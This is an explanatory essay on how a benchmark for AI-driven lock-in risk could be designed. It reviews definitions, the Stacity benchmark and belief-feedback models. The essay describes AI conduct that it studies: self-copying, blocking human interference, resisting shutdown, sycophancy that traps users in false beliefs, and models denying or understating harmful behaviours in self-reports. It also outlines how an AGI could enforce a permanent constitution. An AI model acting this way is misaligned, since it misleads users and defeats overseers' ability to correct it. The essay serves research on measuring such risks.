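# Measuring lock-in risk in large language models: how a benchmark for entrenchment effects could be designed

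## What is lock-in, and what would a measure of it have to capture?

Lock-in is a state in which some feature of the world stays stable for a very long time and resists change. The feature might be a moral belief, a form of government or a distribution of wealth. Economists have long used the word for markets that stay with an inferior product because switching costs too much (the QWERTY keyboard is the standard example, though a disputed one). Writers on artificial intelligence use it more broadly and for much longer periods, ranging from centuries to trillions of years in some arguments.

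One worry about advanced AI is that it could let a government or a company keep itself in power indefinitely. Another is that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could cause lock-in without anyone intending it. These models learn from human writing and answer questions for a great many people. If their answers reinforce what people already believe, and later models learn from what those people write, a society could get stuck with its present errors. Lock-in risk is the probability that a harmful lock-in occurs, and measuring a model's contribution to it means finding out whether the model makes that outcome more likely. The outcome would take too long to observe directly, so any test has to rely on early signs. Which signs matter depends on what counts as lock-in, and people who write about it do not fully agree on that.

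### The main definitions

The longest treatment of the subject is *AGI and Lock-In*, a 2022 report by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. They define AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that matches or beats people, on both quality and cost, at every task relevant to lock-in. In a 2023 interview with the newsletter Future Matters, Finnveden summed up their idea of lock-in as "predictable stability," meaning that a property of the world is locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time. The probability is judged from the standpoint of a highly informed, reasonable observer, so a regime isn't locked in just because it wrongly believes it is permanent.

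Finnveden contrasts this with the definition in Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, where something is locked in if it is almost impossible to change. Ord's definition separates what a civilisation cannot change from what it does not want to change, and Finnveden thinks this distinction stops being useful once people can build AI systems with fixed desires. A state run by such systems would be able to amend its constitution but would never choose to.

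In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill says value lock-in happens when an event makes one value system, or one set of them, take over and persist for an extremely long time. *Value lock-in notes* (Riedel, 2021) defines it more narrowly, using Nick Bostrom's term "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Under this definition, values have locked in if an AGI is the singleton and its values do not change over time. Because the definition includes the mechanism, conformity spread by chatbots would not count, however widespread, unless a single agency also took charge.

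Formation Research, an organisation that works on lock-in risk, wanted a definition that researchers could apply to data. It defines a feature *x* as locked in if *x* stays constant, within reasonable error bounds, from time *t1* to a much later time *t2*. The definition doesn't mention values or AI, so the Great Wall of China counts as locked in, even though some of its bricks have moved.

MacAskill returned to the problem in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) and found lock-in hard to define usefully. A loose standard for when a state of society persists includes cases that nobody would call lock-in, while a strict one excludes a society trapped in endless cycles of boom and bust. MacAskill prefers the formal definition in the Finnveden report: before a certain moment there is notable uncertainty about how a feature will turn out in the long run, and after that moment there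 is much less. This definition allows for continued change. For example, if either the United States or China came to dominate the world after building superintelligent AI, the winner's system of government might change a great deal over later centuries, but the outcome of the contest could still have shaped everything that followed. The definition also makes lock-in a matter of degree, because no one has fixed how much uncertainty is "notable".

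The main difference for measurement is that Formation Research's test looks back over a long enough record and can be applied only once *t2* has passed, whereas Finnveden's can be applied today but requires a forecast. A study of a language model falls between the two, because it has to use weeks or months of observation to support a claim about centuries. Constancy alone is also not enough to show lock-in. A norm that nobody has challenged in fifty years may collapse at the first challenge, which is why the definition at the head of this section includes resistance to change as well as stability.

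### Choosing the feature, the error bound and the time span

Suppose a polling firm asks 1,000 adults in a country every year whether parents may hit a child as punishment, and 70% say yes in the first year. Has this norm locked in?

Someone first has to decide what *x* is. If it is the percentage who say yes, it can stay at 70% for decades while large numbers of people change their minds, as long as the changes in each direction cancel out. If *x* is each person's own answer, the firm has to survey the same people every year, and the same country may look unstable. Two other candidates are the law on hitting children and what parents actually do. These can change at different times. For example, a law may last a generation longer than the belief that produced it.

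The error bound is hard to set. If the norm counts as stable while the figure stays within two points of 70%, about one survey in six with 1,000 respondents will fall outside that band by chance, even if nobody changes their mind. A band of twenty points avoids this problem, but it counts a fall from 70% to 51% as no change, although the country has gone from a clear consensus to a nearly even split. Formation Research sets its bounds case by case, by asking whether people would still describe the feature as fundamentally the same. That seems reasonable, since no single number could suit both walls and moral norms. But it lets a researcher pick the bound after seeing the data, so a benchmark would have to fix it in advance.

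Whether a norm counts as locked in also depends on the time span. If support falls by half a point a year and the bound is five points, the norm passes as stable over ten years but fails over fifty, when support falls by twenty-five points. Any short study will therefore find most slow-moving things "locked in". The only protection is to observe for longer, or to test whether the feature changes under pressure. In the example, such a test might compare how support changed after a well-publicised study of harm to children with how much such evidence ought to have changed it.

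### Belief change, persistence, entrenchment, diversity loss and irreversibility

Discussions of lock-in often run together five different findings. The same example can separate them.

**Change of belief.** Suppose a woman who thinks hitting children is wrong talks to a chatbot and afterwards thinks it is acceptable. The chatbot has influenced her, as teachers, newspapers and friends influence people every day, but she may change her mind back within days. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025), the main theoretical paper on language models and lock-in, accepts that such influence need not be harmful or irreversible.

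**Persistence** is how much of the effect remains after a stated time without further exposure. If someone still holds the new view a year later, the effect has persisted. Persistence alone isn't lock-in, because they may have had no reason to reconsider, and people also keep true beliefs they learned at school.

**Entrenchment** is the process by which a belief becomes harder to change than the evidence for it warrants. Detecting it requires new evidence and a standard for how far that evidence should move a person. Suppose someone is 80% confident (odds of four to one) that hitting children does them no lasting harm, then sees a result that is four times as likely if it does. By Bayes' rule, their confidence should drop to 50%. If it drops only to 75%, their belief is harder to change than it should be. But one person's entrenched belief doesn't lock in the beliefs of a society, and people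 eventually die and their children often disagree with them.

**Diversity loss** is a fall in the variety of ideas or beliefs across a population. It can happen without entrenchment, for example if a million people take the same advice from the same model but would readily drop it for better advice. Entrenchment can also happen without diversity loss, as when a country splits into two camps that stop listening to each other. And variety sometimes falls for a good reason, because people have learned something, as happened with opinion on whether the sun goes round the earth.

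**Irreversibility** means that a change cannot be undone. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* formally defines lock-in as the irreversible entrenchment of a belief, then uses loss of diversity across the group to measure it. Diversity loss is therefore a proxy for an outcome that no one can measure yet, and it is only as good as its link to that outcome. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, treats lock-in as a strict form of path dependency, in which a past choice makes the alternatives unavailable. Irreversibility is the closest of the five to lock-in, but the match is imperfect because in Finnveden's stable AI state, reversal remains possible and nobody chooses it.

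None of the first four amounts to lock-in, and evidence of one is not evidence of the others. For example, a large immediate effect on people's opinions may not persist at all.

### Lock-in by accident and lock-in by design

AI could contribute to lock-in without anyone intending it. Besides the loop in which models learn from people and people from models, a single user can get stuck. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes a "trust trap" in a model of people and their AI assistants. The assistant matches the user's preferences closely, so the user trusts it and relies on it more, which gives it more influence. That influence holds the user to the preferences the assistant learned some time ago. Flattery makes this worse because it hides the mismatch that would otherwise have prompted the user to correct the assistant. A whole society's morals could get stuck in a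 similar way. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that AI systems that do not keep updating their understanding of social values may carry the defects of today's values far into the future.

People could also use AI to bring about lock-in on purpose. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, point out that regimes have always had trouble keeping their supporters loyal, and that loyalty would be much easier to guarantee in AI supporters. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill spells out how a dominant power could make a constitution permanent:

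- It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have its enforcement as a goal.
- It gives that AGI the means to enforce it, for instance by building all police and military robots to obey it.
- It stores copies of the AGI in many places, so that no single accident can destroy it.
- It reloads the original from time to time to check that later versions have not drifted.

Accidental and deliberate lock-in call for different measurements. Evidence of accidental lock-in would come from ordinary conversations in which everybody means well. Most of the relevant facts about deliberate lock-in concern who controls the system, and a test of the model can at best show whether it would help someone attempt it. The dependence of firms and governments on AI services they cannot easily leave falls somewhere between the two.

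Stability is not bad in itself. Formation Research sorts lock-ins into negative, neutral and positive. The negative ones are harmful, oppressive, persistent or widespread. Neutral ones include things that tend to persist and that nobody is trying to change, such as the concept of work. Its candidates for positive lock-ins are mostly safeguards against other lock-ins, such as a permanent rule against banning criticism. MacAskill's lock-in paradox is that a society may have to lock in some institutions to prevent a thorough lock-in of values. Finnveden would also welcome stable institutions that stop a small group from seizing power. Finnveden notes that "predictable stability" includes a democratic, open-minded society that has worked through every argument it can think of and is unlikely to change its mind again. A pure measure of stability would give that society and a permanent dictatorship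 the same score.

A measure of lock-in *risk* needs a judgement about harm as well as a measurement of stability, and that judgement is hard to make neutrally. Many past societies would have counted slavery among the things worth preserving. One way to rely less on this judgement is to score whether a belief still responds to evidence and whether people can still hear opposing views, and to leave open whether the belief is right.

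### Can anything last that long?

The standard objection is that so much happens over a long enough time that nothing done today makes a lasting difference, or at least none that anyone could foresee. The economist Robin Hanson made a version of this objection in his 2022 Overcoming Bias post *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*. MacAskill's book relies on the fact that software can be copied exactly and need never die. Hanson replies that firms, clubs, cities and nations are also roughly immortal, yet their values often change greatly. Software can already be copied perfectly, and it also changes and "consistently rots". Permanent values would therefore require one power to keep its own values fixed and take over everywhere, and Hanson doubts that any AI project would get so far ahead of the rest.

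Holden Karnofsky, in *Weak point in “most important century”*, asks which of the things that have upset stable arrangements so far would survive very advanced technology. He lists the death of rulers, the turnover of generations, the limits on what a government can monitor, natural disasters and the wish to improve things. Technology could reduce all of these. Software that runs a society could also keep many copies of anything important and restore whatever changed, a safeguard that Hanson's rotting software lacks. Karnofsky concedes that competition between societies is an exception that might keep the world changing forever. But competition might also end if the first developer gains an overwhelming lead, if the great powers divide up space by treaty, or if settlements in space are easier to defend than to attack.

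MacAskill adds that past upheaval is weak evidence that upheaval will continue. He compares history to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always comes to rest.

This shows that very long stability is conceivable, but not that it is likely. Finnveden's report claims only that lock-in would be feasible with AGI and a very large amount of coordination and investment, and Karnofsky calls the topic one of the less developed parts of the case. Hanson's doubt about a takeover still stands, because the replies to it only list ways that competition *might* stop.

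MacAskill's idea of "lock-in escape velocity" is probably more useful for measuring lock-in risk now than the argument about billions of years. Leaders who can secure their power for ten years may use those years to secure the next twenty, and those twenty to secure forty more. If so, entrenchment over periods short enough to observe already matters. But these leaders work to stay in power, while no one is working to prolong a belief that a chatbot has strengthened. The argument therefore applies to such beliefs only if something else prolongs them, such as new models learning the belief and repeating it to users.

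### What a benchmark is, and what it can pick up

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks or questions with a fixed rule for scoring the answers. Researchers test different models under the same conditions so that differences in score reflect differences between the models. Most benchmarks test capability, which is what a model can do, such as solve an equation or repair a program. Lock-in risk depends at least as much on propensity, which is what a model tends to do when nobody is steering it. For example, nearly any modern model can write a one-sided defence of hitting children if a user requests one, but that ability doesn't show whether the model would give a one-sided answer to a worried parent asking for advice.

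Whether a model's propensity leads to lock-in in the world depends mostly on how people use the model and respond to it. The same answers have more effect if users trust them, and less if users also talk to other people, such as a doctor or their grandparents. They also have more effect in a product that a whole school system has adopted than in one with a few thousand customers.

The ranking of models can depend on when their effects are measured. Suppose model A moves its users by ten points on a hundred-point scale of opinion, and a tenth of that shift remains after a month. Model B moves its users by four points, and half of that remains. A looks worse on the day of the conversation, but B looks worse after a month, with two points remaining against A's one. If A has a hundred times as many users, it has still shifted far more opinion in total. None of these figures measures whether users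 have become harder to persuade of anything else.

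## What does the existing lock-in benchmark test?

Stacity, a set of 489 yes-or-no items from Formation Research, is the only published benchmark intended to measure lock-in risk in language models. The organisation's founder, Alfie Lamerton, announced it on the forum LessWrong in March 2025. The announcement was originally titled *Stacity: a Lock-In Risk Benchmark for Large Language Models*, but now has the more tentative title *How a Benchmark for Lock-In Might Look*. From the start, Lamerton hoped to measure how risky a model is, or at least to get a proxy for it.

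### How Formation Research built it

Lamerton worked backwards from bad outcomes to questions. A few days before the announcement, Formation Research had published four threat models, meaning routes by which a harmful lock-in might come about:

- An autonomous AI system pursues a goal and stops anyone from interfering.
- A malevolent person uses AI to live forever, or to run a copy of their own mind, and makes their rule permanent.
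- A group with enough power settles how some part of the world will be, whether by majority, by war or by outcompeting everyone else.
- Anti-rational ideologies stop moral and intellectual progress.

Lamerton then listed things a language model might do that would cause such an outcome or help someone else cause it. Existing tests already covered some of these behaviours. For nine others there was no test, so Formation Research added new questions, which a language model wrote. The nine behaviours are:

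- manipulating information systems to spread beliefs
- blocking interference while it holds power
- deciding humanity's long-term future while it holds power
- making decisions for humanity while it holds power
- copying itself when it gets the chance
- ranking its own goals above people's
- producing content so engaging that it may be addictive
- promoting irrational or anti-rational ideas
- letting people depend on it for everything, until they can no longer do things for themselves (Lamerton calls this enfeeblement)

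Five of the nine concern an AI that holds power or is trying to escape human control. The other four could apply to a chatbot that people use today. None is specifically about helping a person seize power, although a malevolent ruler is one of the four threat models.

The remaining items come from five earlier sources. The WMDP benchmark supplies questions about dangerous knowledge, such as how to make biological weapons, and U-MATH supplies university mathematics. Questions about power-seeking and self-preservation come from *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*. Those on corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction or shutdown, come from a paper on steering the model Llama 2. For "malevolent traits" Lamerton used OffensiveLang, a collection of implicitly offensive language. This seems an odd choice, because how a model handles a veiled insult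 is weak evidence of malevolence.

Every item gives the model a statement and two possible answers, yes and no. An invented item on interference might read "If I ran a country's power grid, I would stop the engineers from switching me off", where yes is the worrying answer. For enfeeblement it might be "I would write every one of a student's essays if the student asked me to". A yes to this second item is harder to interpret, since a model might answer yes just because it does what users ask.

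Stacity's data are free to download from the Alamerton account on Hugging Face. The announcement gives no model scores, no count of items in each category and no rule for scoring the answers. Users therefore have to choose their own scoring rule, and the choice matters a great deal.

### What a total score would mean

The simplest scoring rule is to count the answers that indicate risk. For a question about shutdown, the risky answer is the one in which the model resists. For a question about mathematics or weapons, it would have to be the correct answer, since the only reason to include such questions in a test of risk is that a more capable model could do more harm.

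Suppose a shortened version has 100 items, of which 40 test knowledge and mathematics and 60 test disposition. Model A gets 38 of the 40 right and gives a worrying answer to 4 of the 60, so it scores 42. Model B guesses on the knowledge items and gets 20 right, as expected with two options. It gives a worrying answer to 22 of the 60, so it also scores 42, even though it says it would hold on to power much more often than A does. If B's developer then improves its science and mathematics until it also gets 38 right, its score rises to 60, although its disposition has not changed.

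Testing capability makes sense, because a model that would copy itself to other computers but has no idea how to do so poses little danger. But that is a reason to combine willingness and capability more like a product than a sum, since the danger is small if either is close to zero. Adding them lets a high mathematics score offset a low willingness to seize power. Mathematics is also a poor choice of capability to test, because it helps with nearly everything a model does, and most of that is harmless.

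Reporting the two kinds of item separately would fix this, but Stacity would still not measure persistence, entrenchment or diversity loss, because it has no human subjects and no follow-up. Even if a model truthfully answers that it would promote irrational ideas, its answer doesn't show how those ideas would affect anyone.

The benchmark is also badly suited to measuring unintended lock-in. A polite assistant that tells people their existing views are sensible could contribute to lock-in and still answer no to every question about power, copying and manipulation.

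### Do models act as they say they would?

Apart from the capability items, the benchmark is mostly a questionnaire in which a model describes itself. A questionnaire is easy to run, but research from 2026 suggests that models' descriptions of themselves usually aren't accurate enough to show how they behave.

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) compared 12 models' predictions about their own behaviour with what they did in nine existing evaluations. One evaluation measured sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. A user objected to the model's correct answers to exam questions in many subjects, and the researchers compared how often the model gave in for each subject with how often it said it would. Across all nine evaluations, the average correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.04, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Showing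 models the exact test questions raised it only to 0.24. When the researchers asked instead about "capable AI agents in general", the answers predicted the model's behaviour about equally well (0.28). Models seem to know roughly how AI assistants behave, but little about how they themselves differ from other assistants.

The predictions were poor partly because models flatly denied the behaviours. Llama-3.3-70B predicted that it would never give in on any subject. For harmful behaviours, models estimated their own rates to be about 15 percentage points lower than those of AI agents in general. Denial would be a serious problem for Stacity, because many of its target behaviours are obviously bad. If every well-trained model denies that it would block human interference, they all get a perfect score, including any that would block it.

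These correlations compare situations within one model, whereas a benchmark compares models, so they don't settle whether a benchmark could use self-reports. A model's self-reports could be wrong about which subjects it is weakest in and still be right that it gives in more often than other models. But Blandfort and Pawar also compared each model's predictions with other models' behaviour. Even when the models had seen the exact questions, their predictions fitted other models' behaviour almost as well as their own (0.25 against 0.27), which makes it doubtful that self-reports could rank models reliably.

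A test closer to Stacity's format gave a somewhat better result. *AgentHabit* (2026) recorded the habits of 14 models on everyday tasks across 23 dimensions, such as what they do when a user's requirements can't all be met. It then asked each model to pick its own typical behaviour from a list, ten times per question, with the options reordered each time. The models picked the behaviour they most often showed in 50.9% of cases, against 33.3% for random choice. So self-reports contain some information, but they were wrong about half the time, even though these questions invite flattering answers much less than questions about seizing power do.

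The model behaviour that matters most for lock-in is probably advice, since that is how models influence people in ordinary use. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) turned statements from psychological questionnaires into more than 2,000 realistic dilemmas, each with two possible courses of action. It compared how 25 models rated the statements with what the same models advised. For example, models often endorsed thinking before acting but then recommended the impulsive option. The models were instructed to commit to one course of action, so the result applies to users who insist on a clear recommendation.

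Models are also inconsistent about whether to rely on machines, which is relevant to enfeeblement. The older models in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) mostly said they trusted human experts more than algorithms, but favoured the algorithm when they had to choose which to bet on. The typical model favoured the human about 2.6 times as often in its statements as in its choices. A model like this could give a reassuring answer to a Stacity item on dependence and still steer people towards machines in practice.

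The mismatch often makes models look better than they are. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same pattern in three social dilemmas, games where self-interest conflicts with the common good. When asked about their preferences, models expressed more concern for other people and the environment than they showed in their moves. A risk test that errs in this direction gives false reassurance, which is worse than overstating the risk.

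Blandfort and Pawar list several studies in which stated preferences did predict behaviour in particular settings. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026), for example, used models' preferences between entities as its probe. How well statements match behaviour also depends on how researchers ask. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to rank 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, by choosing between them in pairs, then derived a second ranking from the models' choices in concrete moral dilemmas. When models had to pick a side in both parts, the match between the rankings varied widely from model to model. For one large Llama model, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7 when it could also answer "equal preference" or "depends" to the abstract questions, because this removed comparisons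 on which it had no firm view.

The models used these neutral answers at least 48% of the time in the abstract questions, and some used almost nothing else. A yes-or-no format cannot show this. Whether an assistant should do all of someone's work surely depends on who is asking and why, yet a Stacity item would record either answer as a firm disposition. Adding a neutral option does not fully solve the problem, though. When Mahajan and colleagues also allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas, many models chose them so often that the correlation fell to around zero or below.

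### What is the benchmark for?

A reader of the LessWrong announcement asked how Stacity would help in practice, pointing out that search engines and social networks already push particular points of view and that the people who control them already build their own language models.

Formation Research intended to use its evaluations to identify the AI systems most likely to contribute to lock-in, then write to the organisations using those systems and recommend ways to reduce the risk. This requires scores that rank models in roughly the right order, and nobody has shown that Stacity's would. A later section covers how to check this.

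The reader's objection would apply even to a much better questionnaire. An owner can spread their own opinions through a model that doesn't seek power and whose answers accurately reflect that. Lamerton's later post *Here Are The Pathways* describes a related case, in which someone secretly trains a widely used model to favour them in political decisions. The model passes standard evaluations because it favours them only in certain contexts. The post also covers routes to lock-in that depend little on any one model's character, such as a few AI companies gaining so much wealth that they can shape the laws that apply to them. Lamerton concedes in the post that even a precise definition of lock-in "remains extremely hard to operationalise".

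The most useful part of Stacity is probably its list of behaviours. Much earlier writing on lock-in is about whole civilisations and the distant future, but the list names specific things a language model might do, so other researchers can dispute an entry, add another or look for the behaviour directly. Some entries would be fairly easy to observe. Researchers could give a model access to a second computer and see whether it copies itself there, or read tutoring conversations to see how often it gives the answer instead of explaining the method. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) already uses real consequences to study something much simpler, by making 20 models carry out whichever tasks they choose.

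The entries about deciding humanity's future are much harder to test this way, because no model is in a position to decide it. Researchers can ask a hypothetical question or build a simulation. A simulation at least lets them observe what the model does, but a model that recognises the test may behave differently from one that really holds power.

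## How could a language model lock in a false belief, and what does the theory say to measure?

The main theory of accidental lock-in is a mathematical model that Qiu and colleagues presented in 2025 at ICML, a machine-learning conference. In it, a group of people and one language model pass their beliefs back and forth. The group can settle on a wrong answer and grow more and more certain of it, even though nobody lies and everyone keeps collecting sound evidence, because its members count the same evidence again each time it comes back to them.

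### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose 100 people want to know how much sleep teenagers need. Every week, each makes one rough observation of a teenager they know. The observations scatter at random around the true figure, so anyone who averaged only their own observations would get closer to it over time.

Each person has a private estimate, which is the average of their own observations, and an aggregate belief, which combines that average with what they have heard. They share only the aggregate belief. Each estimate has a precision, defined as one divided by its variance, which measures confidence. Precision grows in proportion to the number of observations, so confidence can be expressed as a number of observations, such as ten. To combine two sources, a person adds their precisions and weights each source by its precision. This is correct under Bayes' rule if the sources are independent.

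A round of the model has four steps:

1. Everyone makes a new observation and updates their private estimate.
2. The users tell a chatbot their aggregate beliefs. It can't separate what a user has seen from what the user has heard.
3. The chatbot combines the reports as if they were independent, and tells everyone the result.
4. Each user combines this answer with their private estimate, again as if the two were independent.

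The mistake is in the last two steps, where the user counts their own evidence twice because the chatbot's answer already includes what they told it earlier. They then report the inflated belief to the chatbot, which passes it on to the other 99 users, who count it again. Qiu and colleagues think this resembles real practice, because developers train models on people's preferences as if no model had influenced those preferences, and users tend to see chatbots as neutral third parties.

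People usually discount what others tell them. The model represents this with a trust matrix, a table of how much each member of the group trusts each of the others. A trust of 0 means ignoring someone, and a trust of 1 means taking their confidence at face value. For example, a user with ten observations of their own might hear from a chatbot whose confidence is equivalent to 100 observations. If the user's trust in the chatbot is 0.1, they count its answer as ten observations and move halfway towards it.

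In the chatbot case, the matrix has only two distinct nonzero values. λ1 is how strongly the chatbot learns from each user, and λ2 is how much each user trusts the chatbot. The entries between different users are zero because users don't talk to each other.

### The threshold

Suppose the chatbot's confidence rises by one unit. Each user's confidence then rises by λ2 units. The chatbot learns from all 100 users, so its confidence rises again by 100 × λ1 × λ2 units. For a group of *N* members, made up of one chatbot and *N* − 1 users, this second rise is (*N* − 1) × λ1 × λ2 units. The rises shrink toward zero over repeated rounds if this product is below 1, and grow with each round if it is above 1.

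The trust matrix gives the same answer. Its largest eigenvalue is the factor by which confidence eventually grows when the group applies the matrix again and again. To find it, let the chatbot's confidence be *x* and each user's be *y*, and require that one step multiplies both by the same factor η:

- for the chatbot, (*N* − 1) × λ1 × *y* = η*x*
- for each user, λ2 × *x* = η*y*

Substituting the second equation into the first gives η² = (*N* − 1) × λ1 × λ2. The largest eigenvalue is the square root of this product, so it exceeds 1 exactly when the product does. (The square root appears because a round trip takes two steps.)

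With 100 users and one chatbot, trust of 0.1 each way gives 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, exactly the threshold. Trust of 0.12 each way gives 1.44, so the echo grows by a factor of √1.44 = 1.2 per step.

Above the threshold, the echo grows exponentially while real evidence comes in at a steady rate. If the echo grows by a factor of 1.2 per step, it is about 9,100 times larger after fifty steps, but each person has only fifty times as many observations as at the start. New observations soon carry almost no weight, and the belief stops changing. Qiu and colleagues ran 15 numerical simulations at each of three values of the product. The group's belief approached the truth at 0.9 and at 1.0, though with too much confidence at 1.0. At 1.1, it settled on a false value in all 15 simulations.

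### What the theorem proves

The theorem as printed mistakenly refers to the private estimate when it states that, above the threshold, the probability of converging to the truth is zero. The private estimate is the average of a user's own observations, which trust doesn't affect, so it always converges. The theorem makes sense only if it is about the aggregate belief, whose error is the subject of the proof in the appendix. A user can therefore have excellent evidence of their own and still hold a false belief.

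A "false" belief can also be close to the truth, because the theorem shows only that the final belief won't be exactly right. In the example with trust of 0.12, the typical final error calculated from the equations is about 4% of the spread of a single observation, because the group pools many people's observations before its belief freezes. If single observations are typically off by an hour, the group's final belief is typically off by two or three minutes.

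The main harm is that the group loses most of its ability to learn. It will barely respond if the truth changes, or if better evidence arrives after early evidence that misled everyone in the same way. This is entrenchment, and it would be just as strong if the group's fixed belief happened to be nearly correct.

### How realistic are the assumptions?

The threshold looks far too easy to cross at the scale of real chatbots. With a billion users, trust of about 0.00003 in each direction between user and model would be enough. Qiu and colleagues reply that people scale down their trust as a group grows, since a poll of five million people may influence someone less than a private conversation with five friends.

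Whether this reply works depends on how the chatbot learns. If it averages its users' reports instead of adding up their confidence, λ1 is about 1/(*N* − 1) and the product is λ2. Lock-in would then require users to trust the chatbot more than they trust themselves. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) provide a little evidence on this in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*. They trained one copy of a small model on feedback from mostly Democratic simulated users and another on feedback from mostly Republican ones, then counted how often the copies answered new questions differently. The copies differed on 20.6% of questions with 10 users per question and on 32.9% with 50. The effect grew much more slowly than the number of users, and a less noisy average might explain the growth, but each condition had only one run.

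A second assumption is that trust stays constant, but Qiu and colleagues extend their result to trust that varies between users and over time. Lock-in still follows if trust changes slowly enough and total mutual trust always stays above some constant greater than 1. This total is the sum, over all users, of the chatbot's trust in the user multiplied by the user's trust in the chatbot. (The proof relies on a theorem about "primitive" matrices, and the matrix here is not primitive, but tracing how beliefs pass from the chatbot to users and back leads to the same conclusion.) The extension does not cover what is probably the most important case in practice, in which users catch the chatbot in a mistake and trust it much less afterwards, which could bring the total below 1.

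The model also assumes that users never notice the echo. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated a perfectly rational user who does notice it. The user discusses a yes-or-no fact with a chatbot that, some of the time, picks whichever reply best supports the opinion the user has just given. For each rate of flattery, the researchers ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds and counted how often the user became 99% sure of the wrong answer.

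Users who took the chatbot to be impartial were often misled, and when it always flattered, half of them ended up certain of the wrong answer. Users who knew it might flatter, and estimated how much from its replies, did far better. When it flattered between 10% and 50% of the time, they were still misled more often than they would have been by an impartial chatbot, but at higher rates they noticed the flattery. Restricting the chatbot to true statements also helped, but it could still choose facts that suited the user, and informed users found this harder to detect than made-up facts.

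*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes a similar mechanism, in which an agreeable chatbot picks examples that fit the user's hypothesis, and each example raises the user's confidence without adding any new information about the world. These loops run inside one conversation with no retraining, so they show only how one person could get stuck in a false belief.

Language models can also make the double-counting mistake. In *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave two small models reports labeled as either new observations or repeats of old ones. Although the models had already been trained on tasks of this kind, eight repetitions with no new evidence shifted their answers by about as much as a move from 50% to 73% confidence. Extra training against this mistake cut the shift by about 90%, and the models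 still responded to new evidence. It also reduced errors in a simulated loop where more confident answers led to more repetitions. But ordinary conversations rarely include such labels, so a deployed model would first have to work out where a claim came from.

People in the Bayesian model never stop collecting outside evidence. Above the threshold, a larger steady supply of evidence would make the frozen belief more accurate but would not unfreeze it, because the echo outgrows any steady supply. Qiu and colleagues suggest that fact-checking and abilities that models develop without learning from people might pull a real system away from lock-in, but they leave open how strong these forces are. A user who checks a claim and then stops trusting the chatbot changes λ2, which has a larger effect than adding another observation.

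### The simulation with 100 artificial people

Qiu and colleagues also acted the loop out with language models. A hundred agents running on GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, played members of the public, and the same model played an authority. They discussed four topics from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView:

- whether public discourse has become stupider since Donald Trump's election in 2016
- whether population decline is good for future generations
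- whether *Citizens United*, a US Supreme Court ruling on political spending, was the worst thing to happen to American politics
- whether Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg failed her own ideals by not retiring after her second cancer diagnosis

In each of 200 rounds, the authority drew its opinion from the agents' beliefs. The agents, who were instructed how far to trust it, then consulted it and restated their own views in under ten words. A larger model, GPT-4.1, scored every statement from 0 to 1 between two extreme positions. On all four topics, the agents converged near 0.1 or 0.9. On the Ginsburg topic, they began in two opposing camps and ended in a single cluster near 0.9.

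The instructions may explain part of this. They described the authority as an expert and the agents as keen to learn. They also barred agents from calling the issue complex and required an unambiguous stance, which makes it hard for a group to reach a moderate position.

*Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) points out that training often leaves language models with a preference for certain views, whatever opinions an experimenter gives them at the start. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) shows how far this can shift the opinions of the agents they play. In a test where an undistorted group would have agreed on 0.50, agents built on GPT-5.4 did reach 0.50, but those built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 0.15 and those built on Llama 4 Scout reached 0.01. Each model slightly distorted the opinions it passed on, and the distortions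 built up over 20 rounds. The drift was much smaller when agents kept some attachment to their original views, as most people probably do.

Convergence near 0.1 or 0.9 could therefore come from either GPT-4.1 Nano or the loop. Repeating the runs with other models, and with an authority that ignores the agents' beliefs, would help separate the two causes. The simulation also measures only diversity loss. It can't show whether the agents would have resisted new evidence, because they never received any. Qiu and colleagues want later simulations to include new evidence.

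Simulated people are still useful for testing a measure, because a researcher can build a feedback loop of known strength and see whether the measure detects it. But simulations can't show how much real people trust a chatbot or how much a real chatbot learns from them, and the threshold depends most on those two numbers.

### Does it help if a model learns faster from its users?

In the Bayesian model, a chatbot that learns more strongly from its users brings lock-in closer. Two papers from 2026 differ on whether faster learning is harmful.

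*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, the Google DeepMind paper that describes the "trust trap", models users who each have a personal assistant in a changing world. A user's values move towards what suits the world at rate *w*, and towards the assistant's estimate of those values with strength α. The assistant updates its estimate at rate λ. If the world changes at a constant speed, the user ends up (α + λ)/(λ*w*) steps behind it. With the paper's default values (α = 0.1, λ = 0.1, *w* = 0.05), the lag is 40 steps, compared with 20 if the assistant has no influence. Raising the assistant's learning rate to 0.5 cuts the lag to 24 steps, because a slower assistant pulls users towards their older values.

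This lag stays finite because users don't grow more confident with each exchange, so the world's influence on them doesn't weaken. Permanent lock-in in the Bayesian model depends on confidence growing without limit.

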